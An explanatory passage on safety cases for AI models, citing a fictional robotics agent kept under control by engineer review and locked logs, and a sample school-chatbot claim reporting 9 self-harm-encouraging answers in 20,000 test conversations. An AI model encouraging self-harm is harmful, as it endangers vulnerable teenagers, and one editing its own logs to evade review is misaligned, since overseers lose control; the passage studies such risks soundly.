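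A general-purpose AI model is also a component when another company builds a product on it. Barrett and colleagues argue that these companies would benefit from a safety case for the model, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it is safe enough in a described setting. They note that developers don't currently supply one. In their fictional example, a robotics company wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. The agent's developer might claim that dangerous code will rarely reach a robot, as long as an engineer reviews every change and the agent can't edit its own logs. The robotics company could then check whether its engineers have time for those reviews.

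A scoped safety claim for a chatbot should identify the model, the users, the task, the harm, the test result and the known weak points, and state when the claim expires. For example, a developer selling to schools might write:

> Model X, March 2027 version, answers homework questions in English for students aged 13 to 17. In 20,000 test conversations written by outside teachers, it gave 9 answers that encouraged self-harm. It did worse in long conversations, so the school version ends each one after 45 minutes. This statement does not apply to later versions until we have tested them.

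A school could compare this statement with how its students use the chatbot, and the FTC could check it against the developer's records. The statement is too long for a billboard, but "For homework, in short sessions" would fit and would state two of the main limits. Neither version uses the word "safe", but readers lose little, since a school can judge for itself from the figure of 9 harmful answers in 20,000 conversations.

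Developers could abuse conditions of use by listing so many that no customer could meet them all, and blaming the customer for any harm. A 15-year-old can't negotiate over unreasonable conditions the way a business customer can. If a developer knows that teenagers use a homework chatbot to talk about suicidal thoughts, writing "for homework only" in the terms doesn't protect them. For consumer products, the developer should build the condition into the software wherever it can, as with the 45-minute limit, and test what happens when users ignore the remaining conditions.
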